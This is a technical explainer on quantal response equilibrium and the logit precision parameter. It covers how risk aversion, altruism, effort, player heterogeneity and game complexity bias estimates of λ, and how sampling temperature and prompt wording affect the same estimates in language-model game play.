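A good fit doesn't prove that the shape of the utility function is the cause. Goeree and colleagues also tried a model in which people misjudge probabilities, and it fitted Ochs's data almost as well. They were sceptical of it because the estimates implied that people underweight small probabilities, whereas other experiments usually find that people overweight them.

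The estimates of r carried over between experiments, but the noise estimates did not. They correspond to precisions of roughly 7, 24 and 100. Goeree and colleagues suspect that differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures explain the variation, and they point out that switching from dollars to pennies changes the noise parameter a hundredfold.

### Concern for the other player

Goeree and colleagues mention social preferences as another possible cause of the discrepancies but do not estimate them. Such preferences could matter in the running game, where a column player can lose at most 1 by choosing wrongly but can give the row player 9.

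For column players with λ = 0.5 who expect U 88% of the time, choosing L instead of R costs 0.76 on average and raises the row player's expected payoff by 7.8. If they value the row player's money at 5% of their own, that gain is worth 0.39, and the net cost of L falls to 0.37. They now choose L 45% of the time instead of 41%. A researcher who assumes they are selfish will estimate λ at 0.24, less than half the true value. If they value the row player's money at 10% of their own, L becomes slightly the better choice, and the best-fitting selfish λ is zero.

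Concern for others can also produce the main pattern cited as evidence for QRE. If both players give the other's money a weight of 5% and make no mistakes, the equilibrium share of U is 63% with a prize of 9 and 54% with a prize of 4, close to the observed 64% in game A and 55% in game D. But the same weight predicts an L share of only about 10% in game A, and a U share of 53% in game B, where people chose U 63% of the time. This simple kind of altruism can't replace noise and risk aversion, though it could be present alongside them.

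### Effort and noise without an opponent

Lottery choices involve no beliefs about another player, so researchers can use them to study noise separately from such beliefs. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) analyses 55 such choices by each of 1,224 Canadian high school seniors, who could win real money.

One model has two kinds of noise. Cognitive noise is a random shift in a person's risk aversion from one choice to the next, and it remains even when the person tries hard. Inattention is the chance that a choice doesn't reflect the person's preferences at all, and effort reduces it. Effort should depend on the difficulty of the task and the size of the stakes, so varying these helps to separate the two kinds of noise.

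The students made more mistakes from low effort when a task was complex, when the stakes were low, and when they were tired. On the simpler of two common task designs, knowing whether a student's estimated risk aversion was above or below the point of indifference explained 75% of the variation in choices between students. On the more complex design, it explained 20%.

Leaving effort out of the model hardly changed the estimates of risk aversion from the simpler tasks, but it biased those from the complex tasks by about 50% for the median student. The direction of the bias depended on the task and on the student's true risk aversion. So modelling noise incorrectly can distort estimated preferences, just as modelling preferences incorrectly can distort λ. The logit rule accounts for the effect of stakes on errors but not for complexity or fatigue, which can only show up as a different λ.

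Belzil and Jagelka also describe a problem with adding noise to a curved utility function. Suppose a person chooses between 4 for sure and an even chance of 9 or 1, with utility x^(1−r)/(1−r) and λ = 5. The logit rule gives the safe option a probability of 82% when r = 2, but only 65% when r = 5 and 57% when r = 10. Beyond a certain point, the rule predicts that more risk-averse people will choose the gamble more often, because their utility function is so flat that the two options have nearly the same utility.

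Rescaling utility so that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, as Goeree and colleagues do, solves the problem in this example. The probability of choosing the safe option then rises from 85% at r = 2 to 92% at r = 5. But λ now depends on which outcomes are best and worst, so its values are hard to compare across games.

### Language models and sampling temperature

Experimenters can't directly set the amount of noise in human players' choices, but with a language model they can control one source of it, the random sampling of text. The model gives each candidate token (a word or part of a word) a score, then draws one with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the sampling temperature. This is the logit rule with scores in place of payoffs and 1/T in place of λ.

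If a language model answered with a single token, and its scores were b times the expected payoffs, its choices would have λ = b/T, where T is the sampling temperature. Halving the temperature would double the fitted λ without changing the model.

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) raise this problem in a correction of their earlier work. They had fitted λ to the choices of seven language models, all sampled at T = 1, and they now say the estimates mix the models' preferences with the sampling. They tried to separate the two by having Claude Haiku 4.5 play a bluffing game against itself at four temperatures. It bluffed in 57% of the relevant rounds at T = 0.3, 65% at 0.5, 50% at 0.7 and 55% at 1.0. With ten games at each temperature, the differences could easily be chance. A proper test would need access to the token scores.

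The audit found that other factors had also affected the estimates of λ. The utility formula used in the fit assumed that players received the amount they claimed, which was not how the actual game paid them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one model often ran out of tokens before answering, and the software recorded its empty replies as defections. The published λ of 1.10 for that model reflected this default, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun retracted it.

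Even for the five models with usable answers in the bluffing game, a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted held-out decisions better than QRE did. GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ of the five, 1.11, when the fit used all its claims, but its λ fell to zero when the fit used only its decisions about whether to bluff. It bluffed in 11% of those decisions, whereas λ = 0 predicts 50%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore treat λ as a summary of the choices under a particular payoff formula, not as a measure of rationality.

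*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) varied the stakes and the temperature in the matching game from Goeree and Holt's experiment. The row player's largest prize was 2, 4 or 8 times a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000. The six language models responded strongly to the relative size of the prize. When they reasoned before answering, they chose the top row about half the time at a multiple of 2 and 95% to 99.7% of the time at a multiple of 8. Goeree and Holt's human subjects chose it 96% of the time in the equivalent game.

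The absolute size of the prizes made little difference. A tenfold increase moved no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. Individual cases moved more, but without a trend. When Gemma 4 answered immediately as the column player at a multiple of 8, it chose the left column in 21% of replies with a base prize of $10, 40% with $100 and 25% with $1,000. If λ per dollar and beliefs had stayed constant, raising the base prize from $10 to $100 would have cut the share from 21% to less than one reply in 500,000.

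A rule based on payoff ratios, such as the power version of Luce's rule, would fit this pattern better than a logit rule with a fixed λ per dollar. But the dollars were hypothetical, and Foster notes that scaling up hypothetical payoffs also leaves people's risk aversion unchanged, while scaling up real ones increases it.

Foster varied the temperature T for three models that answered immediately. The effect was in the expected direction but smaller than expected. As T rose from 0.25 to 1.25, Qwen3.8's share for the top row at a multiple of 8 fell from 77% to 65%. This roughly halved the log odds, whereas a pure b/T relation would cut them to a fifth.

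Much of the remaining variation came from the wording of the prompts. Foster used twelve versions of each game, differing only in the letters that named the actions and the order in which the actions appeared. At T = 0.25, Qwen3.8 gave the same answer at least 95% of the time in 122 of 216 prompt versions, but the answer often changed with the letters or the order. Pooling the versions makes these nearly fixed responses look like random choice, so fitting λ to the pooled shares would treat them as noise.

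## Differences between players and between games

Pooling data from different people can mislead a researcher, much as pooling data from different prompts can. Suppose half the players have a precision of 0.1 and the other half have a precision of 1, so the average is 0.55. Each player chooses between two actions, and the researcher fits a single λ to their combined choices.

| Payoff difference | Better action, λ = 0.1 | Better action, λ = 1 | Better action, everyone | Fitted λ |
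|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 63% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 60% | 98% | 79% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 73% | 100% | 87% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 88% | 100% | 94% | 0.14 |

The fitted λ is below the players' average in every row, and it falls as the stakes rise, although nobody's precision changes. With a payoff difference of 4, the precise half chooses the better action 98% of the time. Nearly all the mistakes come from the imprecise half, so the fitted λ mostly reflects their choices.

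Risk aversion also makes a fitted λ fall as stakes rise, so the fall alone is not enough to identify the cause. Many choices from each person would help, because a mixture of people would leave each person's own λ the same at every stake, while risk aversion would lower it as stakes rise.

### Why a single estimate is too low

Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proved that the bias always has this direction when players choose between two actions with different expected payoffs. His result requires all players' choices to follow the same formula, with only λ differing between players. The curve that relates the probability of the better action to the payoff difference must also get flatter as the difference grows. The logit and probit rules meet this condition, as does any rule derived from payoff shocks with a single-peaked distribution.

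The proof relies on the probability of choosing the better action rising more slowly as λ increases. The average of the probabilities at two values of λ is therefore always below the probability at their midpoint. With a payoff difference of 4, a player with the average precision of 0.55 would choose the better action 90% of the time. The two halves of the population choose it 60% and 98% of the time, which averages 79%, so the single λ that matches the population must be below 0.55.

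Golman also showed that the fitted λ approaches the true average as the payoff difference shrinks towards zero, and that in the logit model it approaches the precision of the least precise person in the population as the difference grows.

He illustrates the consequences with a game that Guyer and Rapoport published in 1972. One action was worth 1 more than the other whatever the opponent did, and 90% of the 214 subjects chose it, which gives λ = ln 9, or 2.20. If the subjects consisted of two equal groups, the less precise group must have had a λ of at least 1.39, but the other group's λ could have been arbitrarily high. Suppose the two values were 1.39 and 461. If we divide all payoffs by 100, the single λ of 2.20 predicts that 51% will choose the better action. The mixed population would choose it 75% of the time, and a researcher who fitted a single λ to this second game would report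 a value of 108.

More generally, Golman proved that for any estimate from one game, some mixture of players could produce any other estimate in another game. A weaker prediction still holds across games, which is that smaller payoffs cannot make mistakes rarer. If 10% of people choose the worse action, at least 10% should choose it after the payoffs shrink.

With three or more actions, a single λ usually can't reproduce the population's choices exactly, and the proof no longer applies. Golman therefore ran 8,013 simulations of logit players. The single estimate was below the true average λ in 93% of them, and on average it was 85% as large. The exceptions are possible because the fitted model predicts play slightly different from the population's, which also changes the expected payoffs.

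### What players believe about each other's precision

A model can instead let λ vary across players, but it must specify what players believe about one another. According to Rogers and colleagues, in the version of QRE that McKelvey and colleagues considered, each player believes everyone else is exactly like them. In Rogers and colleagues' own heterogeneous QRE, players know the whole distribution of precision, while in their truncated QRE, players know only the part below some limit.

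In the running game, the first two assumptions lead to somewhat different play when half the players in each role have a precision of 0.1 and half have a precision of 1.

| Assumption | Share of U | Share of L |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a precision of 0.55 | 84% | 41% |
| Precisions of 0.1 and 1, correct beliefs | 77% | 43% |
| Precisions of 0.1 and 1, each player thinks others are the same | 75% | 40% |

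In the truncated version that Rogers and colleagues fitted, level-0 players have a precision of zero, level-1 players γ, level-2 players 2γ, and so on. The shares of players at each level follow a Poisson distribution. Beliefs work as in quantal cognitive hierarchy, but players who think further ahead also choose more precisely.

With the usual level shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 and γ = 0.5, row players choose U 80% of the time and column players choose L 47% of the time. As γ grows, everybody above level 0 comes closer to always choosing the best response, and these frequencies approach 85% and 35%, the same as in the cognitive hierarchy model without noise. Rogers and colleagues prove this convergence for almost all finite games. A single family of models can therefore include both differences in precision and differences in depth of reasoning between players.

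### Seventeen games and a bet

To compare the models, Rogers and colleagues had 74 students at Caltech and UCLA play 17 matrix games once each. Twelve of the games were rescaled versions of Stahl and Wilson's. The table shows the log-likelihood of the 1,210 choices, first with the same parameters in every game and then with separate parameters for each game. Random play scores −1,329, and a model that reproduced the observed shares exactly would score −1,055.

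| Model | Same parameters in all games | Separate parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy without noise above level 0 | −1,239 | −1,103 |
| QRE with one precision | −1,192 | −1,134 |
| Heterogeneous QRE | −1,183 | −1,132 |
| Truncated QRE | −1,164 | −1,093 |

The best single precision was 0.10 per point. The heterogeneous version spread players evenly between 0 and 0.24, with an average of 0.12, so the single estimate was too low, as we would expect from Golman's result. Allowing for this spread improved the fit by 9 points, which is highly significant for one extra parameter, but it raised the predicted probability of a typical choice by less than 1%.

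Truncated QRE has the same number of parameters as heterogeneous QRE and improved on the model with a single precision by 28 points. Players' beliefs about others seem to have mattered more than how much the players differed. An estimated 21% of people were at level 0, 33% had a precision of 0.11, 26% had a precision of 0.22, and the rest had higher precisions.

Noise above level 0 helped mainly by making it possible to use the same parameters across games. When each game had its own parameters, truncated QRE beat the noiseless cognitive hierarchy by only 10 points, and in 7 of the 17 games it fitted best when players above level 0 made no mistakes. When the games shared parameters, it led by 75 points.

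The same students also played 25 rounds of a betting game with four equally likely states, A to D. Player 1 learned only whether the state was in the first pair (A or B) or the second (C or D). Player 2 learned whether it was A, D, or one of B and C. A bet took place only if both players agreed, and otherwise each received 36 on average.

| State | Player 1's payoff from the bet | Player 2's payoff from the bet |
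|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 15 |
| D | 19 | 51 |

Player 2 should refuse to bet in state A. If player 1 knows the state is A or B, a bet can then take place only in B, so she should refuse too. If player 2 knows the state is B or C, a bet can then take place only in C, which is bad for player 2, who should also refuse. By the same reasoning, player 1 should refuse when she knows the state is C or D. In equilibrium, no bet takes place.

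Players mostly avoided the obvious mistakes. Player 2 bet 5.5% of the time in state A and 96.7% of the time in state D, but about 45% of the time with the information "B or C". QRE with a single precision couldn't fit both patterns well, and predicted 12.9% in state A and 78.7% in state D. Letting precision vary between players didn't help, since the best-fitting spread was zero. Truncated QRE predicted 4.8% and 95.2%, and raised the log-likelihood by 27 points. In that model, people who choose carefully can still think that others are careless, which makes a bet with partial information look worthwhile.

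Some prediction errors were not caused by differences between players. One of the 17 games was the running game with a prize of 4 and with D and R each listed twice. QRE predicted that 51% of row players would choose U, because the logit rule counts two copies of D as two options, but 78% chose U in the experiment. The heterogeneous version fitted this game no better, and its estimate of precision also depends on counting the duplicates as separate options.

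### Letting precision vary by game

In Rogers and colleagues' data, giving each game its own λ improved the fit of QRE by 58 points, of which about 8 would be expected by chance. If a fixed mixture of players explained why the best-fitting λ changes from game to game, the heterogeneous model should have captured most of this improvement with the same parameters in every game, but it captured only 9 points. An even spread may be the wrong shape for the distribution, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something about the games also matters.

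Seventeen games are too few to find out what, but the data set of Zhu and colleagues, with 2,416 two-by-two games, is large enough to try. The games come from 1,208 payoff tables, each seen from both players' sides. Payoffs were whole numbers from 1 to 50, and one randomly selected game paid a cent per point. Each of 4,673 people played 20 games with changing partners. Zhu and colleagues left out games whose only equilibrium requires randomising, such as the running game.

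They place models on the scale from random guessing (0%) to their neural network (100%) with a completeness score:

completeness = (error of random guessing − error of the model) / (error of random guessing − error of the network)

Errors are the average squared difference between the predicted and observed share of players choosing an action, in games held out from training. Random guessing had an error of 0.0875 and the network 0.0073. A level-1 model with logit noise and risk aversion had an error of 0.0218, so its completeness, the share of the network's improvement over random guessing that it achieved, was 0.0657/0.0802, or 82%. Zhu and colleagues averaged this with a similar score based on the share of variance explained. They used only the second score for Nash equilibrium, because the squared error of equilibrium was 0.1625, almost twice that of random guessing. Equilibrium usually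 predicts that everybody will choose the same action, so its squared error is large when many don't.

A score of 100% means that a model predicts as well as the network, not that it predicts perfectly. But with about 39 people per game, even a perfect model would have an error of roughly 0.004 from chance alone, so a model could do only slightly better than the network.

| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
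| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Level 1, fixed precision | 82% |
| Level 2, fixed precision and fixed belief precision | 86% |
| Level 1, precision varies by game | 91% |
| Level 2, precision and belief precision vary by game | 96% |
| Mixture of levels, everything varies by game | 97% |

These figures come from the 2025 journal version, which gives 22% for equilibrium, compared with 24% in the preprint. All the other models in the table include risk aversion.

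In the last three models, a neural network takes a game's eight payoffs as input and outputs a precision, which goes into the ordinary logit formula. The network has no data on how people played the held-out games, so it cannot fit the precision to their choices. Zhu and colleagues also trained the models on these data and tested them on 500 new games with new people. On the new games, the level-2 model with varying precisions had an error of 0.0102, compared with 0.0160 for the fixed version.

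Letting people's own precision vary by game helped more than letting the precision they attribute to others vary. The level-2 model reached 94% with only the first change and 74% with only the second, compared with 86% with neither. A more flexible model can do worse only by overfitting or training badly, so the 74% is weak evidence about how stable people's beliefs are.

The fitted precision averaged 9.28 for people's own choices and 1.09 for the choices they expected from others. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a gap in the same direction. Zhu and colleagues' level-2 model has no level-0 players, so its low belief precision could again result from leaving them out.

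### The complexity index

Zhu and colleagues suspected that precision was lower in games that are harder to think about. To find out which features of a game were associated with low precision, they reversed the sign of the precisions from the level-2 model, so that higher numbers meant noisier play, and regressed the result on 18 features. They used LASSO, a method that penalises large weights and sets the weights of unhelpful features to zero, which left seven features.

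| Feature | Weight in the index |
|---|---|
| Own highest payoff minus the other player's highest payoff | 0.85 |
| Some equilibrium gives both players their highest payoff | −0.80 |
| Variance of own payoffs | 0.40 |
| Steps of reasoning needed to reach a stable choice | 0.38 |
| Own highest payoff | 0.30 |
| Trade-offs between own actions | 0.28 |
| How far the game is from treating both players alike | −0.09 |

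In the running game, U's payoff is 9 higher than D's if the column player picks L and 1 lower if the column player picks R. The average size of these differences is 5 and U's average advantage is 4, so the trade-off measure is 5 − 4 = 1. The measure is zero when one action is never worse than the other.

The index is the weighted sum of these features, each rescaled to comparable units. Anyone can calculate it from a payoff table without observing any choices.

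People took longer over games that scored high on the index, as expected if it measures difficulty. The correlation between score and time was 0.21 in the main experiment and 0.23 in the follow-up with 500 new games. People in the follow-up also reported how certain they were that they had made their best decision, and their uncertainty had a correlation of 0.24 with the index. In both experiments, choices responded less sharply to payoff differences in high-scoring games.

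### Difficulty or other errors

The correlations are the best evidence that varying precision reflects difficulty, because Zhu and colleagues did not use response times or stated certainty to build the index. But the correlations imply that the index explains only 4% to 6% of the variation between games in either measure. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, since each game's figure is an average or median over a limited number of people.

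Letting precision vary by game can also hide mistakes elsewhere in a model. With two actions, some positive λ reproduces any observed share exactly, as long as most people choose the action with the higher expected payoff in the model. In Goeree and Holt's matching game, for example, 96% of row players chose the top row when one payoff was $3.20, and 92% chose the bottom row when that payoff was 44 cents. A level-1 model predicts the majority choice in both cases, and with 40 cents as the unit of payoff, it fits both shares perfectly with precisions of 1.1 and 5.4.

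The two versions' tables have the same layout and differ in one payoff, but by these numbers people were five times as precise in the second. This could suggest that the second version was easier, and the index would also rate it as easier, mainly because the row player's highest payoff is lower. If the row players' utility is the square root of money, however, the second precision is only three times the first, and the rest of the apparent difference in difficulty came from assuming the wrong utility function.

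The weights in the index raise the same doubt. Zhu and colleagues had expected a larger highest payoff to make a game easier, but it was associated with noisier play. The feature with the biggest weight also increases with a player's own highest payoff. We would see this pattern if people responded less than proportionally to money, beyond what the model's single risk-aversion parameter captures. It could also reflect concern for others, since people who can win much more than their opponent may settle for a fairer outcome. A conflict between money and fairness might slow people down and leave them less certain, so the response times and certainty ratings don't rule out this explanation.

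The seven features in the index together explain a third of the variation in the fitted precisions.

Letting precision vary by game also makes the theories harder to tell apart. When both precisions varied, level 2 scored 96%, level 3 94% and QRE 95%. These models make conflicting assumptions about how people form beliefs, so they can't all be right. A high score with varying precision is therefore stronger evidence that a model ranks the two actions correctly than that it describes how people reason.

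### Complexity in language models

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, adapted the idea of a complexity index to 144 two-by-two games in which each player ranks the outcomes from 1 to 4. They used a fixed list of game-theoretic criteria to identify a recommended action in each game, then measured how often people and four language models chose it.

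Players chose the recommended action less often as games became more complex. The correlation was −0.44 for people and between −0.40 and −0.42 for Llama-3.1 and two versions of Qwen2.5. It was −0.18 for GPT-OSS, which reasons before answering and chose the recommended action most of the time. But in complex games the payoffs may also favour that action less strongly. When Ferraz and colleagues held the payoff advantage constant, only Llama still showed a decline clearly different from zero.

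A fixed λ already implies more mistakes when the payoff advantage is small, so a raw link between complexity and mistakes is no reason to let λ vary. Zhu and colleagues' index avoids part of this problem because they built it from precisions, not error rates. But the correlations they report with response time and uncertainty don't control for the payoff advantage, and people may hesitate simply because two actions have nearly equal payoffs.

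Ferraz and colleagues also looked inside the models, and their results show that systems with almost identical fitted precisions can process payoffs quite differently. The two versions of Qwen2.5, one with and one without the additional training that teaches a model to follow instructions, made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases, and their choices implied precisions of 2.04 and 1.92. Just before the answer, however, the internal preference for one answer over the other rose with the payoff advantage about eight times as steeply in the instruction-trained version. When Ferraz and colleagues strengthened the internal signal for the payoff advantage, preferences in games where both players have a dominant action moved about four times as far in that version.

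### Noise around one level or a mixture of levels

Language models also help separate two sources of variety in a population, because a researcher can run many copies of the same player. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes play the game of guessing two thirds of the average. Each model's guesses concentrated at one or two numbers, whereas human guesses form several clusters.

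A higher sampling temperature generally spread the choices more widely around the same point, much as a lower λ does, but it did not create the separate clusters that a mixture of levels produces. The largest model barely responded to temperature and guessed 44.44 at every setting. That number matches no level if level-0 players average 50, but a player who starts from 100 reaches it in two steps.

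Teo pooled models with different settings to bring the variety of their guesses closer to that of humans. On a relative measure of spread, a single configuration scored 0.109, the pooled group 0.179 and the human data 0.200. The improvement is consistent with the view that human variety comes partly from differences between people. But two populations can have the same spread and different clusters, so this comparison does not show that the pooled models reproduce the human mixture of levels. Teo interprets the guesses using level-k theory but does not estimate a precision parameter.

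Estimating a player's level also requires a game in which different levels choose different actions. Level-1 and level-2 row players in the running game both choose U, so their choices don't reveal which level they are. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) object that earlier studies fitting truncated QRE and cognitive hierarchy models to language models had not checked whether their games gave each level its own action.

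In one of the games Zhang and Sarkar built for this purpose, two players each ask for a number from 50 to 70. Each receives the number they ask for, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 less than the other player's or 8 if it is exactly 1 less. If level 0 asks for 70, level 1 asks for 68, level 2 for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

Even in such a game, low precision can make a player's level hard to identify. Zhang and Sarkar gave language models 30 past choices by an opponent, generated with a logit rule on payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A level-1 opponent asks for 68 about 96% of the time when λ = 10, 30% when λ = 3, and 10% when λ = 1. A player choosing purely at random would ask for it 5% of the time.

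The four models tested usually responded correctly when a description told them how deeply the opponent reasoned. When they had to infer that depth from past choices, their accuracy fell sharply, by amounts that varied between games. In the tests with descriptions, most errors came from reasoning the wrong number of steps rather than from choosing the wrong response to the opponent they assumed. Fitting a low precision to those errors would treat mistaken beliefs as careless choices.
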